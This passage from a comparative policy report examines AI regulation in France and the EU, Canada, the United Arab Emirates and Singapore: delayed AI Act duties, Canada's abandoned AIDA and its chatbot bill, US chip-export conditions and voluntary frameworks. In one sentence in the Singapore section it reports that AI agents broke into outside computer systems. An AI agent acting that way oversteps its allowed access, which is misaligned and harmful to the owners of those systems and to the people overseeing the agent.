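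Britain gave a different reason for refusing, saying that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address harder questions of national security. France had moved away from safety without winning over Washington, and the vague text had given Britain a reason to stay out as well. Macron returned to the subject in November 2026 with the voluntary Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

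### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Macron had also promised at the summit that Europe would simplify its rules. In November 2025, at a meeting on digital sovereignty in Berlin, France and Germany jointly called for a 12-month delay to the duties for high-risk AI. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus the next day. It must have drafted the proposal before the Berlin meeting, but the joint request showed that the two largest member states would back a delay.

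European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is the final version, in force since 27 July 2026. The delay it grants is at least as long as the one France had sought:

| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
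| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The official reason for the delay is that the technical standards companies were to follow were late, as were many of the national authorities that would supervise those companies. That is a fair reason to postpone, since a hospital supplier can't easily comply with unfinished standards. It would also have applied without any race against the United States or China, although EU lawmakers cite competitiveness elsewhere in the same regulation.

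The delay will have a lasting effect, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. A company that starts selling a recruitment program in November 2027 can go on selling it without meeting the duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

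The Omnibus leaves the frontier duties almost unchanged. It does not amend the articles on systemic risk, developers' duties, the Commission's powers over models or fines. Under the amended article on codes of practice, the Commission can no longer approve a code through a formal legal act and instead publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. This makes little practical difference, because signing a code never gave a developer an automatic presumption that it was complying with the law.

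The amendment strengthened supervision in one respect by giving the AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying model. For these systems, the Office can inspect business premises in the EU, copy records and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. The AI Office, rather than the French authorities, therefore supervises Mistral's chatbot as well as its models.

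France thus helped secure more time for companies that use AI in sensitive areas, but not for frontier developers. Its joint request with Germany had concerned only the high-risk rules. By 2026 France also had less reason to reopen the frontier duties, since Mistral had signed the code and most of the other companies subject to those duties were American.

### INESIA and the French supervisors

France set up its own evaluation body, the National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA), on 31 January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. It has no separate legal status and is a partnership of four existing bodies: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government team that analyses digital platforms. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry steer it jointly.

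INESIA studies risks to national security, tests models' performance and reliability, and supports the bodies that apply AI rules. It uses experts France already employs, but each of them also has another job. Like Britain's AISI, it cannot compel a developer to hand over a model. The European Commission can do so once the model is on the European market, so French evaluators, unlike British ones, have a legal route to information through the Commission.

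National authorities supervise most other uses of AI, including most high-risk systems. The Act required governments to name these authorities by 2 August 2025. France published its plan the following month, but it still needed a vote in parliament. The plan divides the work among regulators that already know each field, coordinated by the consumer protection and anti-fraud directorate, DGCCRF. For example, the data protection authority, CNIL, would handle many uses of biometric data, and the media regulator, Arcom, would share responsibility for deepfakes.

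This resembles Britain's reliance on existing regulators, except that the French regulators would enforce a single shared law, backed by fines. They cannot punish the developer of a general-purpose model, but if they suspect that a model breaks the Act, they can ask the Commission to use its powers.

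## Canada: a failed AI bill and the strategy that replaced it

Canada proposed a general AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), in June 2022, before ChatGPT existed and two and a half years before South Korea passed its own. The bill died in January 2025, and the government has not revived it. Ministers have since funded computing and AI adoption, and have proposed narrower bills on chatbots and privacy. The chatbot bill was still in committee on 5 December 2026, and neither bill contains duties specific to frontier AI.

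### What AIDA would have required

AIDA was one part of Bill C-27, which also rewrote the privacy law for companies. Its main duties covered "high-impact" systems. A company responsible for one would have had to:

- identify and reduce the risks of harm and biased output;
- monitor whether its safeguards worked;
- keep records;
- publish a plain-language description of the system;
- tell the industry minister if the system caused, or was likely to cause, material harm.

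The minister could demand the company's records and require an audit, according to the summary in openparliament.ca's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022). If a high-impact system created a serious risk of imminent harm, the minister could order the company to stop using or supplying it. BLG (2022), a Canadian law firm, noted that the minister could also publish information about such a system.

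Under the bill, a company that neglected its duties on high-impact systems could be fined up to C$10 million or 3% of its global revenue, whichever was greater. The maximum rose to C$25 million or 5% for the most serious offences, such as knowingly or recklessly supplying a system that was likely to cause serious harm and then did. Individuals could go to prison for those offences. Even C$10 million is more than 300 times the highest fine in South Korea's AI Basic Act.

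But the bill left ministers to define "high-impact system" later by regulation, so Parliament was debating heavy penalties without knowing which companies might have to pay them.

### The 2023 amendments

The industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, tried to fix this in November 2023, seven months after the bill had gone to committee. The amended text listed seven classes of high-impact use:

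- decisions about employment;
- decisions about whether to provide someone with a service, and at what price;
- biometric identification and analysis;
- moderating and ranking online content;
- health care and emergency services;
- decisions by courts and tribunals;
- policing.

It also added duties for general-purpose systems, which Champagne's letter to the committee (Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, 2023) listed as one of five areas of change. Deeth Williams Wall's *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (2023) reproduces the definition, which covered any AI system designed to be used, or adapted for use, in many fields and for many purposes, including some its developers had not foreseen. Before releasing such a system, a developer would have had to assess its foreseeable harms, take measures against them and test whether those measures worked. If the system generated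 text, images or sound, the developer would also have had to make its best efforts to let the public recognise the output as AI-generated.

These duties had no compute threshold, so they would have covered the largest American models and much smaller ones, including those of the Canadian developer Cohere. That made them broader than duties limited to frontier models and probably harder to defend, since a start-up with a modest general-purpose model would have faced the same basic obligations as OpenAI.

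The definition of harm was narrow by comparison. It covered physical or psychological harm, property damage and economic loss, but only when an individual suffered them. A model that helped spread false information in an election might harm the public as a whole without clearly harming any one person in these ways.

### Why the bill died

On 6 January 2025 Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign as prime minister, and the governor general prorogued Parliament at his request. Prorogation ends a session and any government bills that have not passed, so C-27 died along with many others.

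When AIDA died, it was still in committee after more than 20 months. Objections from both sides explain much of the delay.

Companies complained of uncertainty. In a committee hearing recorded by openparliament.ca, one MP, who was especially concerned about small firms, described "a great deal of unease" in industry about AIDA's lack of detail and about criminal liability for companies that used high-impact systems. The list of seven classes partly addressed this complaint, but it came late, and MPs had to study what was in effect a substantially new bill.

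Civil liberties groups objected that the government had drafted the Act without adequate public consultation, as Law360 reported. They also criticised an exemption for AI that private companies build solely for national security agencies. Sharon Polsky, of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, said the bill treated Canadians as consumers rather than as people with a fundamental right to privacy, and let businesses judge for themselves whether their use of data affected anyone.

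Another witness correctly told the committee that developers would not have had to disclose who collected and labelled the data behind their AI systems, according to openparliament.ca. The witness also said the bill ignored these people, which was slightly overstated. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin pointed out that AIDA seemed to place duties even on an outside company that only supplied anonymised data to a developer.

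The third complaint was that the industry minister, who was supposed to help Canadian AI companies grow, would also have investigated them. AIDA would have created an AI and Data Commissioner, but the commissioner's job, according to the law firm Blakes, was to help the minister enforce the Act. The amendments would have strengthened the commissioner's role without creating a separate regulator. South Korea also gives one minister both roles.

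The bill died when Parliament was prorogued, but none of these objections made a law impossible. After the April 2025 election, the new government could have reintroduced the amended text or separated it from the privacy reforms. It did neither, because government policy had changed.

### From lighter rules to a strategy built on trust

Mark Carney, who has since called on middle powers to act together, became prime minister in March 2025. Two months later he made Evan Solomon Canada's first minister for AI. In his first major speech, that June, Solomon said Canada had put too much weight on warnings and regulation and would now focus on AI's economic benefits. He also doubted that one country could do much to constrain the technology when the United States and China did not want to. Jonathan Reynolds made the same argument in Britain 18 months later.

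Solomon's case had softened by the time Carney launched the national strategy on 4 June 2026. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026) warned that countries leading in AI would shape markets, standards and the balance of power. But it also described safety as a condition for success and said trust is "not a brake on innovation". The government's main worry was that Canadians weren't using AI enough. Only 12% of businesses used it to produce goods or services between mid-2024 and mid-2025, and the government wants 60% by 2034.

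The strategy attributes the problem to low trust in AI and poor knowledge of it. In a survey of 47 countries by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, Canada ranked 42nd for trust in AI systems and 44th for AI training and literacy. Half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity.

Canada has no AI law, yet its small and medium-sized firms use AI less than those in France and Germany, where the EU's AI Act applies. According to the same document, about 8% of these firms have adopted AI in Canada, against 18% in France and 26% in Germany. The comparison doesn't support the case for lighter rules, but it can't prove that regulation is harmless either, because the Act's duties for high-risk uses have not started yet.

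Most of the promised safety actions are voluntary or involve spending. The government will create a certification scheme for trustworthy AI products, work on watermarks and cooperate with frontier companies to protect critical systems from attack. The government does not propose to replace AIDA. Instead, the strategy signalled targeted laws for particular risks, according to DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36* (2026). On the day of the launch, CFJC Today's *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy* (2026) described the strategy as "light on timelines and details".

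### Money for computing and for the safety institute

Trudeau's government had already set aside the largest sum, C$2 billion over five years for computing, in its 2024 budget. That December it divided the money into up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers, up to C$700 million to attract private investment in data centres and up to C$300 million to help smaller companies pay for computing. Carney's first budget, in November 2025, assigned about C$926 million to public AI infrastructure, but C$800 million of that came from the earlier allocation.

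The 2026 strategy adds a goal to build a "world-leading supercomputer" by 2031. It also includes more than C$2 billion for AI adoption and literacy, some of it previously announced, according to Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty*. Ministers justify the computing plans partly by citing sovereignty, because Canadian organisations depend on foreign providers.

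The paper also counts a Canadian company among the world's few developers of frontier models, presumably Cohere, which it lists among Canada's model developers. That is generous, since Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations had no Canadian entry. A European-style threshold would probably not have applied to Cohere at that time.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. That was a fortieth of the sum for computing and less than a third of the initial funding for Britain's institute. It sits within the industry department and both funds and conducts research. The strategy promises C$50 million to expand the institute's work on emerging risks, technical research and "transparent evaluations" of AI models.

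No Canadian law requires a developer to let the institute test anything. Like Britain's AISI, the institute depends on developers' consent, but it has less money and leverage. AIDA would not have given it a right to test models either, but would have let a minister demand a developer's records and pass on what they showed.

### The chatbot and privacy bills

Six days after the strategy came out, the government introduced the Safe Social Media Act. One division of the bill deals with chatbots. House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) defines them as publicly accessible AI systems that converse in a human-like way and could be used to simulate a lasting relationship, such as a friendship or therapy. General assistants like ChatGPT would probably qualify, because the definition depends on what the system can do, not how the company markets it.

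The bill would cover services with a large number of users, plus smaller ones that the government designates as a significant risk. Their operators would have to take adequate measures to stop a chatbot from:

- producing harmful content, such as material that incites violence or encourages a child to self-harm;
- pretending to be a human being or a licensed professional;
- manipulating users into an emotional attachment that may cut them off from other people;
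- encouraging suicide or serious violence.

If a user expresses an intention to commit suicide, self-harm or seriously hurt someone, the chatbot must immediately break off the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. Each operator must also give a new Digital Safety Commission a safety plan that describes the chatbot's risks, its safeguards and how well those safeguards work. The commission could send inspectors, demand documents and order a company to comply.

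A few of these provisions touch on the dangers of frontier models. The harmful content includes material that gives someone the skills to commit terrorism, so the bill would cover a chatbot that helped a terrorist make a biological weapon. But the bill regulates a service only once the public can use it, so it would not cover a powerful model that a company uses only internally or supplies only to selected businesses.

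Bill C-36, introduced on 15 June, would replace a privacy law that is more than 25 years old. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, it contains rules on automated decisions but no separate AI statute. Companies would have to give people explanations when they use automated decision systems. The law firm WeirFoulds notes that C-36 has no equivalent of AIDA's risk assessments, measures against bias, public reporting, ministerial orders or AI offences. The bill had not reached its second-reading debate by July, according to the progress page in Parliament of Canada's *C-36* (2026).

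The highest fines have hardly changed since 2022, although the duties have:

| | AIDA, as amended | Bill C-34 | Bill C-36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Companies with high-impact or general-purpose AI | Large social media and chatbot services | Companies that handle personal data |
| Main duty on AI | Assess and reduce risks | Limit harmful output and respond to crises | Explain automated decisions |
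| Enforcement | Industry minister and a commissioner in the department | Digital Safety Commission | New privacy regulator |
| Highest fine (whichever is greater) | C$25 million or 5% of global revenue | C$20 million or 5% of global revenue | C$25 million or 5% of global revenue |

Ministers were evidently willing to threaten American companies with large penalties. They were less willing to impose general duties on AI developers.

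C-34 also repeats one of AIDA's mistakes by leaving key details to later regulations, including the number of users that brings a chatbot under the law, any further types of harmful behaviour, and the exemptions. Michael Geist, a law professor who opposes much of the bill, counts dozens of key issues that it leaves open. One MP defended the omissions by saying that a bill dealing with all of these issues would run to 1,500 pages. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) calls that claim implausible.

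### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, six of them at the secondary school. According to the newsletter AI Governance Lead (2026), OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and planning" in June 2025, and members of the company's safety team had recommended telling the Canadian authorities. The newsletter is anonymous and relies on other reports, but British Columbia's central complaint is also that OpenAI failed to notify the police.

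British Columbia sued OpenAI in California on 21 September, claiming that "one telephone call" to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) could have prevented the killings (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026). Families of the victims had already sued there. That week the province's attorney general said she had asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to cover accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026).

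OpenAI is challenging an order from the provincial privacy commissioner to hand over documents about the shooting, The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026) reported in October. In November it asked the American court to dismiss the lawsuits and keep the chat records sealed. It argued that conversations with AI deserve the same constitutional protection as books and video games, according to McIntyre's *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (2026). Even when a Canadian regulator has the legal power to demand information, a foreign company may take a long time to comply.

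The federal government responded with Bill C-34. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported that Marc Miller, the minister responsible for the bill, cited Tumbler Ridge when he defended it in committee. Ottawa had wanted an online harms law before the shooting, but its earlier bill, which died in the same prorogation as AIDA, was about social media. C-34's rules on users who threaten violence, and on when a company should call the police, fit the facts of Tumbler Ridge too closely to be a coincidence.

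The shooting therefore revived support for binding duties, but only for a particular kind of product. Surprisingly, C-34 does not require companies to notify the police of potential violence, which is the issue that matters most to British Columbia. The commission must issue guidelines on when a company "should notify" the RCMP that someone may kill or seriously injure another person. A company's safety plan must describe its criteria for such reports, but only "if any" exist.

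Caution is reasonable here because people write violent things to chatbots for many reasons, including fiction and despair. A company facing large fines for missing a threat would probably report far too many of these messages. A narrower duty, limited to cases where the company's own staff have concluded that an attack is likely, would avoid most of this over-reporting. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the campaign group AI Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill an important first step whose effect depends on the details, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026).

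### A lost protection or an avoided mistake?

Canada had no binding AI law at the time of the shooting, and AI Governance Lead complains that this left families to seek accountability in California. But AIDA would probably not have helped them. The government expected to spend about two years on consultation and regulations after the bill passed, so even if Parliament had approved it in January 2025, the main duties would probably not have applied by February 2026. AIDA would also have required companies to report harm to the government, not to the police.

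The loss is clearer in hiring and general-purpose models. Under the amended AIDA, a company using AI to screen job applicants would have had to look for bias and reduce it. Under C-36, a rejected applicant could get an explanation, which helps only someone who suspects a problem and has time to pursue it. Canada also gave up a requirement that developers of general-purpose models test their safeguards before release.

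Those who think Canada avoided a mistake when AIDA failed point to the burden the bill would have put on a small industry. When the government published a voluntary code for advanced generative AI in September 2023, Tobi Lütke, the head of the Canadian e-commerce company Shopify, refused to support it and said that Canada needed builders, not more referees. That code carried no penalties, so he would probably have opposed AIDA too.

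The better argument against AIDA is that it was poorly designed. Its most important term was undefined at first, its regulator was under the minister for industry, and it covered small developers as well as large ones. Canada was probably right not to pass it in that form, but these flaws are reasons to write a better law, with an independent regulator and a threshold that exempts small companies. The government has already accepted an independent regulator for chatbots. MPs are due to start amending C-34 in the new year. The Liberals have a majority, so Miller can decide which changes to accept.

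## United Arab Emirates: building computing capacity under American conditions

The UAE has no known general AI law and places no legal duties on frontier developers. The strictest rules on its AI industry come from Washington. The government is building data centres that need American chips, and the United States decides who may have them. Its conditions are designed to keep the chips from reaching China, but they don't require anyone to make a model safe.

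### What governs AI in place of a general law

The UAE appears to have no general AI law. The best official evidence is from June 2026, when the prime minister announced a Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data, whose tasks include developing AI legislation, according to Ata's *New federal body to lead UAE's AI and digital government agenda*. On 1 October, Nidal Al Tunaiji, a columnist for the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, still called AI legislation a "historic opportunity" for the country. Neither source proves that no law followed, but none was publicly known by early December.

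The National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031 has eight objectives, most of them about investment, talent and the use of AI in industry and government. The last concerns governance and regulation. A 2024 charter adds 12 principles, including safety, privacy and human oversight, but companies face no penalty for ignoring them.

The federal data protection law of 2021 is binding and lets people object to automated decisions that seriously affect them, so a job applicant could challenge a rejection by an employer's software. But it exempts government bodies that hold personal data, as well as the security and judicial authorities, so it would not help someone wrongly flagged by a police system.

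The new authority has also taken over the Emirates Data Office, the body meant to supervise that law. The AI minister, Omar Al Olama, leads the authority, which reports to the Cabinet. The same organisation must therefore protect personal data and increase AI's contribution to the economy, a conflict similar to the one in South Korea's science ministry.

Two financial free zones, the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) and Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), have their own commercial laws, courts and data protection rules. Since 2023 the DIFC has required companies to tell people when autonomous systems process their personal data, and has imposed extra duties for high-risk processing. ADGM can impose fines of up to $28 million for breaches of its data rules, far above the maximum in South Korea's AI law.

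These rules cover personal data at companies in the zones, not the dangers of a powerful model. They may soon affect more people, because a decree-law announced in November 2026 lets companies in the financial centres serve customers in the rest of the country (Jain, 2026, *UAE eases rules for financial free zones to do business on mainland*).

### State-backed companies and their models

Varela Sandoval and colleagues describe four strategies for middle powers, including aligning with an AI superpower. The UAE is a clear example of alignment. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, the country's main AI company. MGX, a state-backed fund, invests in AI and other technology.

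The country also develops its own models. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), which belongs to the Abu Dhabi government, makes the Falcon series. Falcon 180B, released in 2023, has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens:

6 × (180 × 10⁹) × (3.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations

That is less than 40% of the European Union's compute threshold and less than 4% of South Korea's. The Falcon models that TII released over the next two years were smaller.

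The K2 models come from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which works with G42. The first K2 Think, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model released in September 2025, was based on an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but a later version used a base model that the university had trained itself. American limits on chips did not stop Emirati researchers from downloading a Chinese model, and their use of it made the country's "sovereign" AI less independent.

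### Planned and working capacity in Abu Dhabi

The UAE is much closer to the frontier in computing than in models. During President Donald Trump's visit in May 2025, the UAE and US governments announced a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus. At full size, it could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). The first part is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion project involving G42, OpenAI, Oracle and other companies.

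Most of this capacity does not exist yet:

| | Capacity | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Full project | 5 gigawatts | Planned, probably across several sites |
| Stargate UAE | 1 gigawatt | Under construction |
| First phase of Stargate UAE | 200 megawatts | Two buildings complete |

*UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported the completion of the two buildings on 8 December. Working capacity also requires installed chips, power and cooling. Even if everything in them is running, the buildings provide only 4% of the planned total capacity.

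The war with Iran has changed the plan for the later phases. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. According to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), officials now expect to spread these phases around the country. They are also considering air defences and underground buildings, and may put the most sensitive data inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

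Even the first phase would be large enough to train a frontier model. If each Nvidia H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling, the first phase's 200 megawatts could run roughly 140,000 of them. At half their peak speed, they would reach South Korea's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a little over two weeks. A company could therefore train a model above that threshold in Abu Dhabi, where no law would require it to assess the risks.

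### Who may receive the chips

The present American conditions are in an export rule that took effect on 10 July 2026. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), advanced AI chips still need a licence unless the final recipient and all end users are on an approved list:

| Recipient in the UAE | Does it need a licence for advanced chips? |
|---|---|
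| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No, until 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | No |
| MGX | Yes, but the US government intends to review applications favourably |
| Other companies | Yes, unless they win approval |

The exemption for government agencies does not extend to state-owned companies or contractors. Other companies can apply to join the list. The US commerce secretary decides within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser.

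G42 and Core42 have the least secure position on the list because they must "become U.S. companies" by April 2027 or apply again to keep their approval. This is an unusual demand, since G42 is a national champion controlled by the UAE's security adviser. *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, points out that the rule doesn't explain what becoming a US company involves.

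### Security, reporting and China

The Emirati government accepted broad security conditions when the two countries announced the campus. It promised strict measures to prevent diversion of chips or computing power to unauthorized users, and both governments agreed to tighten checks on customers. The computing power was to be "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft.

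In November 2025 the US Commerce Department licensed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements. Morgan Lewis says some Emirati companies have built compliance systems covering physical security, cybersecurity and diversion to meet the terms of earlier authorisations. The United States also keeps an export control officer in the UAE.

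The July rule removed one of these checks by ending official review of each sale to an approved company. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) cites a former Commerce Department official who said there would be no more room for debate within the administration. Licences for G42 had been controversial partly because the company might serve Chinese customers. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, objected to giving G42 licence-free access despite reported concerns about diversion to China.

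Some limits on China remain. Reuters reported that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States in return for American technology. Approval under the July rule also doesn't override other American controls on how buyers use the chips and whom they supply.

A newer rule covers remote access, because a Chinese company could rent computing power in a foreign data centre without importing chips. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips going to data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

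The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, wanted to stop companies from getting around the restrictions through third countries (BIS, 2026). The rule probably applies even to approved companies in the UAE, because their approval doesn't exempt them from such controls.

### Why the American rules bind but don't make models safe

These conditions are more binding than anything in Emirati AI policy because the UAE has no good substitute for American chips. A company faces no penalty for breaching the AI charter, but G42 could lose its next shipment if it breaches the export rules, and deliberate violations can lead to up to 20 years in prison under US law. The April deadline gives Washington extra leverage because G42 must keep American officials satisfied while it is still filling its data centres.

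The UAE has therefore accepted more regulation in order to compete and grow, in the unusual form of foreign control over part of its AI industry. Canada, by contrast, dropped its AI bill when it turned to promoting growth.

But the July rule governs who receives the chips, not how they use them. It doesn't require an approved company to test a model, report an accident or assess whether its software could help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI could train a dangerous model in Abu Dhabi without breaking the rule. Renting the same chips to a Chinese hospital group would raise export control problems, even for harmless medical research.

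The US government's reasons for the rule included the UAE's help against Iran, its role in trade and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. These reasons also suggest that Washington was rewarding an ally and protecting a technological lead.

The conditions still have some value for safety. Good physical security and cybersecurity make it harder to steal a powerful model, and checks on customers may catch a criminal who wants to rent thousands of chips. But the conditions do little to stop an approved developer from releasing a model too early or misjudging what it can do.

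Hosting the chips also does not guarantee access to the best models. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said that Stargate UAE would have enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the world's most advanced AI. But the American export order on Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed that the US government can withhold models even when it allows chip exports.

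### The developers' safety frameworks

Developers are mainly responsible for safety. G42 and TII signed the Seoul commitments of May 2024. Signatories promised that by the Paris summit in February 2025 they would publish a framework setting out which risks they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits.

G42 published its framework just before the summit. The framework sets "frontier capability thresholds", the points at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. G42's summary lists two areas, biological threats and offensive cybersecurity, and mentions autonomous operation and advanced manipulation only as possible additions. In its announcement, however, the company said the thresholds also covered risks from autonomous decision-making.

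If a model approaches a threshold, G42 promises to add safeguards, change how the system behaves or limit its deployment. That leaves the company a lot of discretion. The timing also matters for models such as K2, which anyone can download, because G42 can't limit their deployment once other people have copies.

G42 says that METR and SaferAI, two organisations that study AI risk, helped with its framework. The company also promised internal audits, a yearly external review and a transparency report. But the board that oversees compliance and responds to incidents consists of four G42 executives, including the general counsel and the head of technology risk, according to Aletihad, an Abu Dhabi newspaper. No Emirati law requires a regulator to check the board's decisions. The external review is the most promising safeguard, provided that the reviewers are independent and G42 publishes their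 findings.

TII appears to have done less than G42, the national security adviser's company. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 published frameworks, including G42's but none from TII. Cohere of Canada and Naver of South Korea are also on the list, so being a smaller developer is not much of an excuse. The risk from today's Falcon models is probably modest, but it is awkward for the government that its own institute seems to have missed a commitment that G42 met.

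### Quick decisions and weak accountability

Emirati officials present speed as a strength of their system. In June 2026 the state news agency WAM praised a model of "proactive legislation" that prepares for change instead of merely keeping up with it. The political system makes this speed possible because the president can issue federal laws by decree and the Federal National Council, the country's parliament, is only advisory. The new AI authority combined the work of three bodies without the long arguments such a merger might cause elsewhere.

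The UAE appointed the world's first AI minister in 2017 but still had no general AI law nine years later, whereas South Korea passed one even during a political crisis. The Emirati government has moved quickly to build data centres, reorganise departments and make deals, so the absence of binding duties on AI developers looks deliberate.

Concentrated power also makes it harder to hold the main companies to account. Besides controlling G42 and advising on national security, Sheikh Tahnoun chaired Abu Dhabi's council on AI and advanced technology when the campus was announced. An official who thought a G42 model was unsafe would work for an authority that reports to the Cabinet, and would have to challenge Sheikh Tahnoun, the president's brother.

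The courts offer only a partial remedy. Those in the two financial free zones employ experienced foreign judges and are well regarded in commercial disputes, but there is no safety duty for them to enforce. Journalists also face legal risks, since federal law makes it a crime to spread false rumours online or publish material that damages the state's reputation. The report that the campus plan was changing came from a foreign news agency, whose six sources all insisted on anonymity.

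That leaves the US government as the strongest outside check on G42, and its independence is also in dispute. According to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), MGX invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, a company linked to the Trump family. Warren says the royal behind G42 and MGX also secretly bought 49% of World Liberty. Her allegation doesn't show that the investment influenced the July rule, but it is a good reason for Congress to examine how G42 and MGX received special treatment.

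## Singapore: voluntary frameworks and narrow laws

Singapore has no general AI law and places no legal duties on frontier developers. The government publishes detailed voluntary guidance for companies that use AI, and legislates only against particular harms such as election deepfakes and online scams. Ministers spoke more openly about stricter rules in the second half of 2026, after AI agents broke into outside computer systems. By early December, however, no bill on frontier AI had appeared.

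### Why ministers have avoided a general law

Josephine Teo, now the minister for digital development and information, said in May 2024 that Singapore was "not starting at ground zero", according to the Tech for Good Institute's *Assurance as Infrastructure*. She meant that existing laws already covered many of the harms AI can do. Her ministry repeated the argument in a reply to Parliament on 7 July (MDDI, 2026), giving the example that employers will have to hire fairly under the coming Workplace Fairness Act whether or not they use AI.

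A second reason is the speed of change. In February 2026, after Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok, an MP asked whether Singapore would require content filters and watermarks for high-risk tools. MDDI replied that testing standards and technical solutions were "still developing".

Singapore also wants to host AI companies. In May 2026 Teo announced a new version of the national AI strategy that would make the country a global testing hub for industrial AI and AI agents, as Galvez (2026) reported in *Singapore refreshes AI strategy to support industrial-scale deployment*. This ambition discourages heavy legal duties on developers, but it gives the government a reason to take testing seriously, because an untrusted testing hub would be of little use to companies.

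The July reply mentions neither Singapore's small market nor its reliance on foreign developers, though both probably matter. Frontier developers might delay launches in a country of about six million people, so there is reason to be cautious in regulating them. But that risk is a poor reason to avoid AI rules for banks and hospitals, which can't easily move away.

### What the voluntary frameworks ask of companies

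The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which both regulates and promotes the technology and media industries, produced most of the general guidance. Its 2024 framework for generative AI gives the most guidance to model developers. It recommends that they test their models before release, let outsiders test them too, report incidents and help people recognise AI-generated content. Developers should also publish a summary of the training data, test results, known risks and safeguards, but they face no penalty if they publish nothing.

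The January 2026 framework for AI agents is for companies that deploy them, whether they build the agent or buy it. According to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), these companies should:

- choose suitable tasks and limit what the agent can access and do;
- decide at which points a person must approve its actions;
- use technical controls and tests throughout its life;
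- tell users what it can do and train them to use it responsibly.

An expanded version followed in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Dayos, a Singapore company that uses an agent to handle its staff's IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it and whether a person could realistically check it. The agent handles the simplest 60%, such as password resets, without an engineer. It needs an engineer's approval for another 30% and doesn't touch the riskiest 10%, which include security changes.

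AI Verify is a set of tests that a company can run on its own AI system. Technical tests can show, for example, whether a lending model makes more mistakes about one group of applicants than another, or whether small changes to the input disrupt its results. Other tests check the company's procedures. AI Verify then produces a standardised report for regulators and other interested parties, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. There is no pass mark, so a poor result doesn't keep a product off the market.

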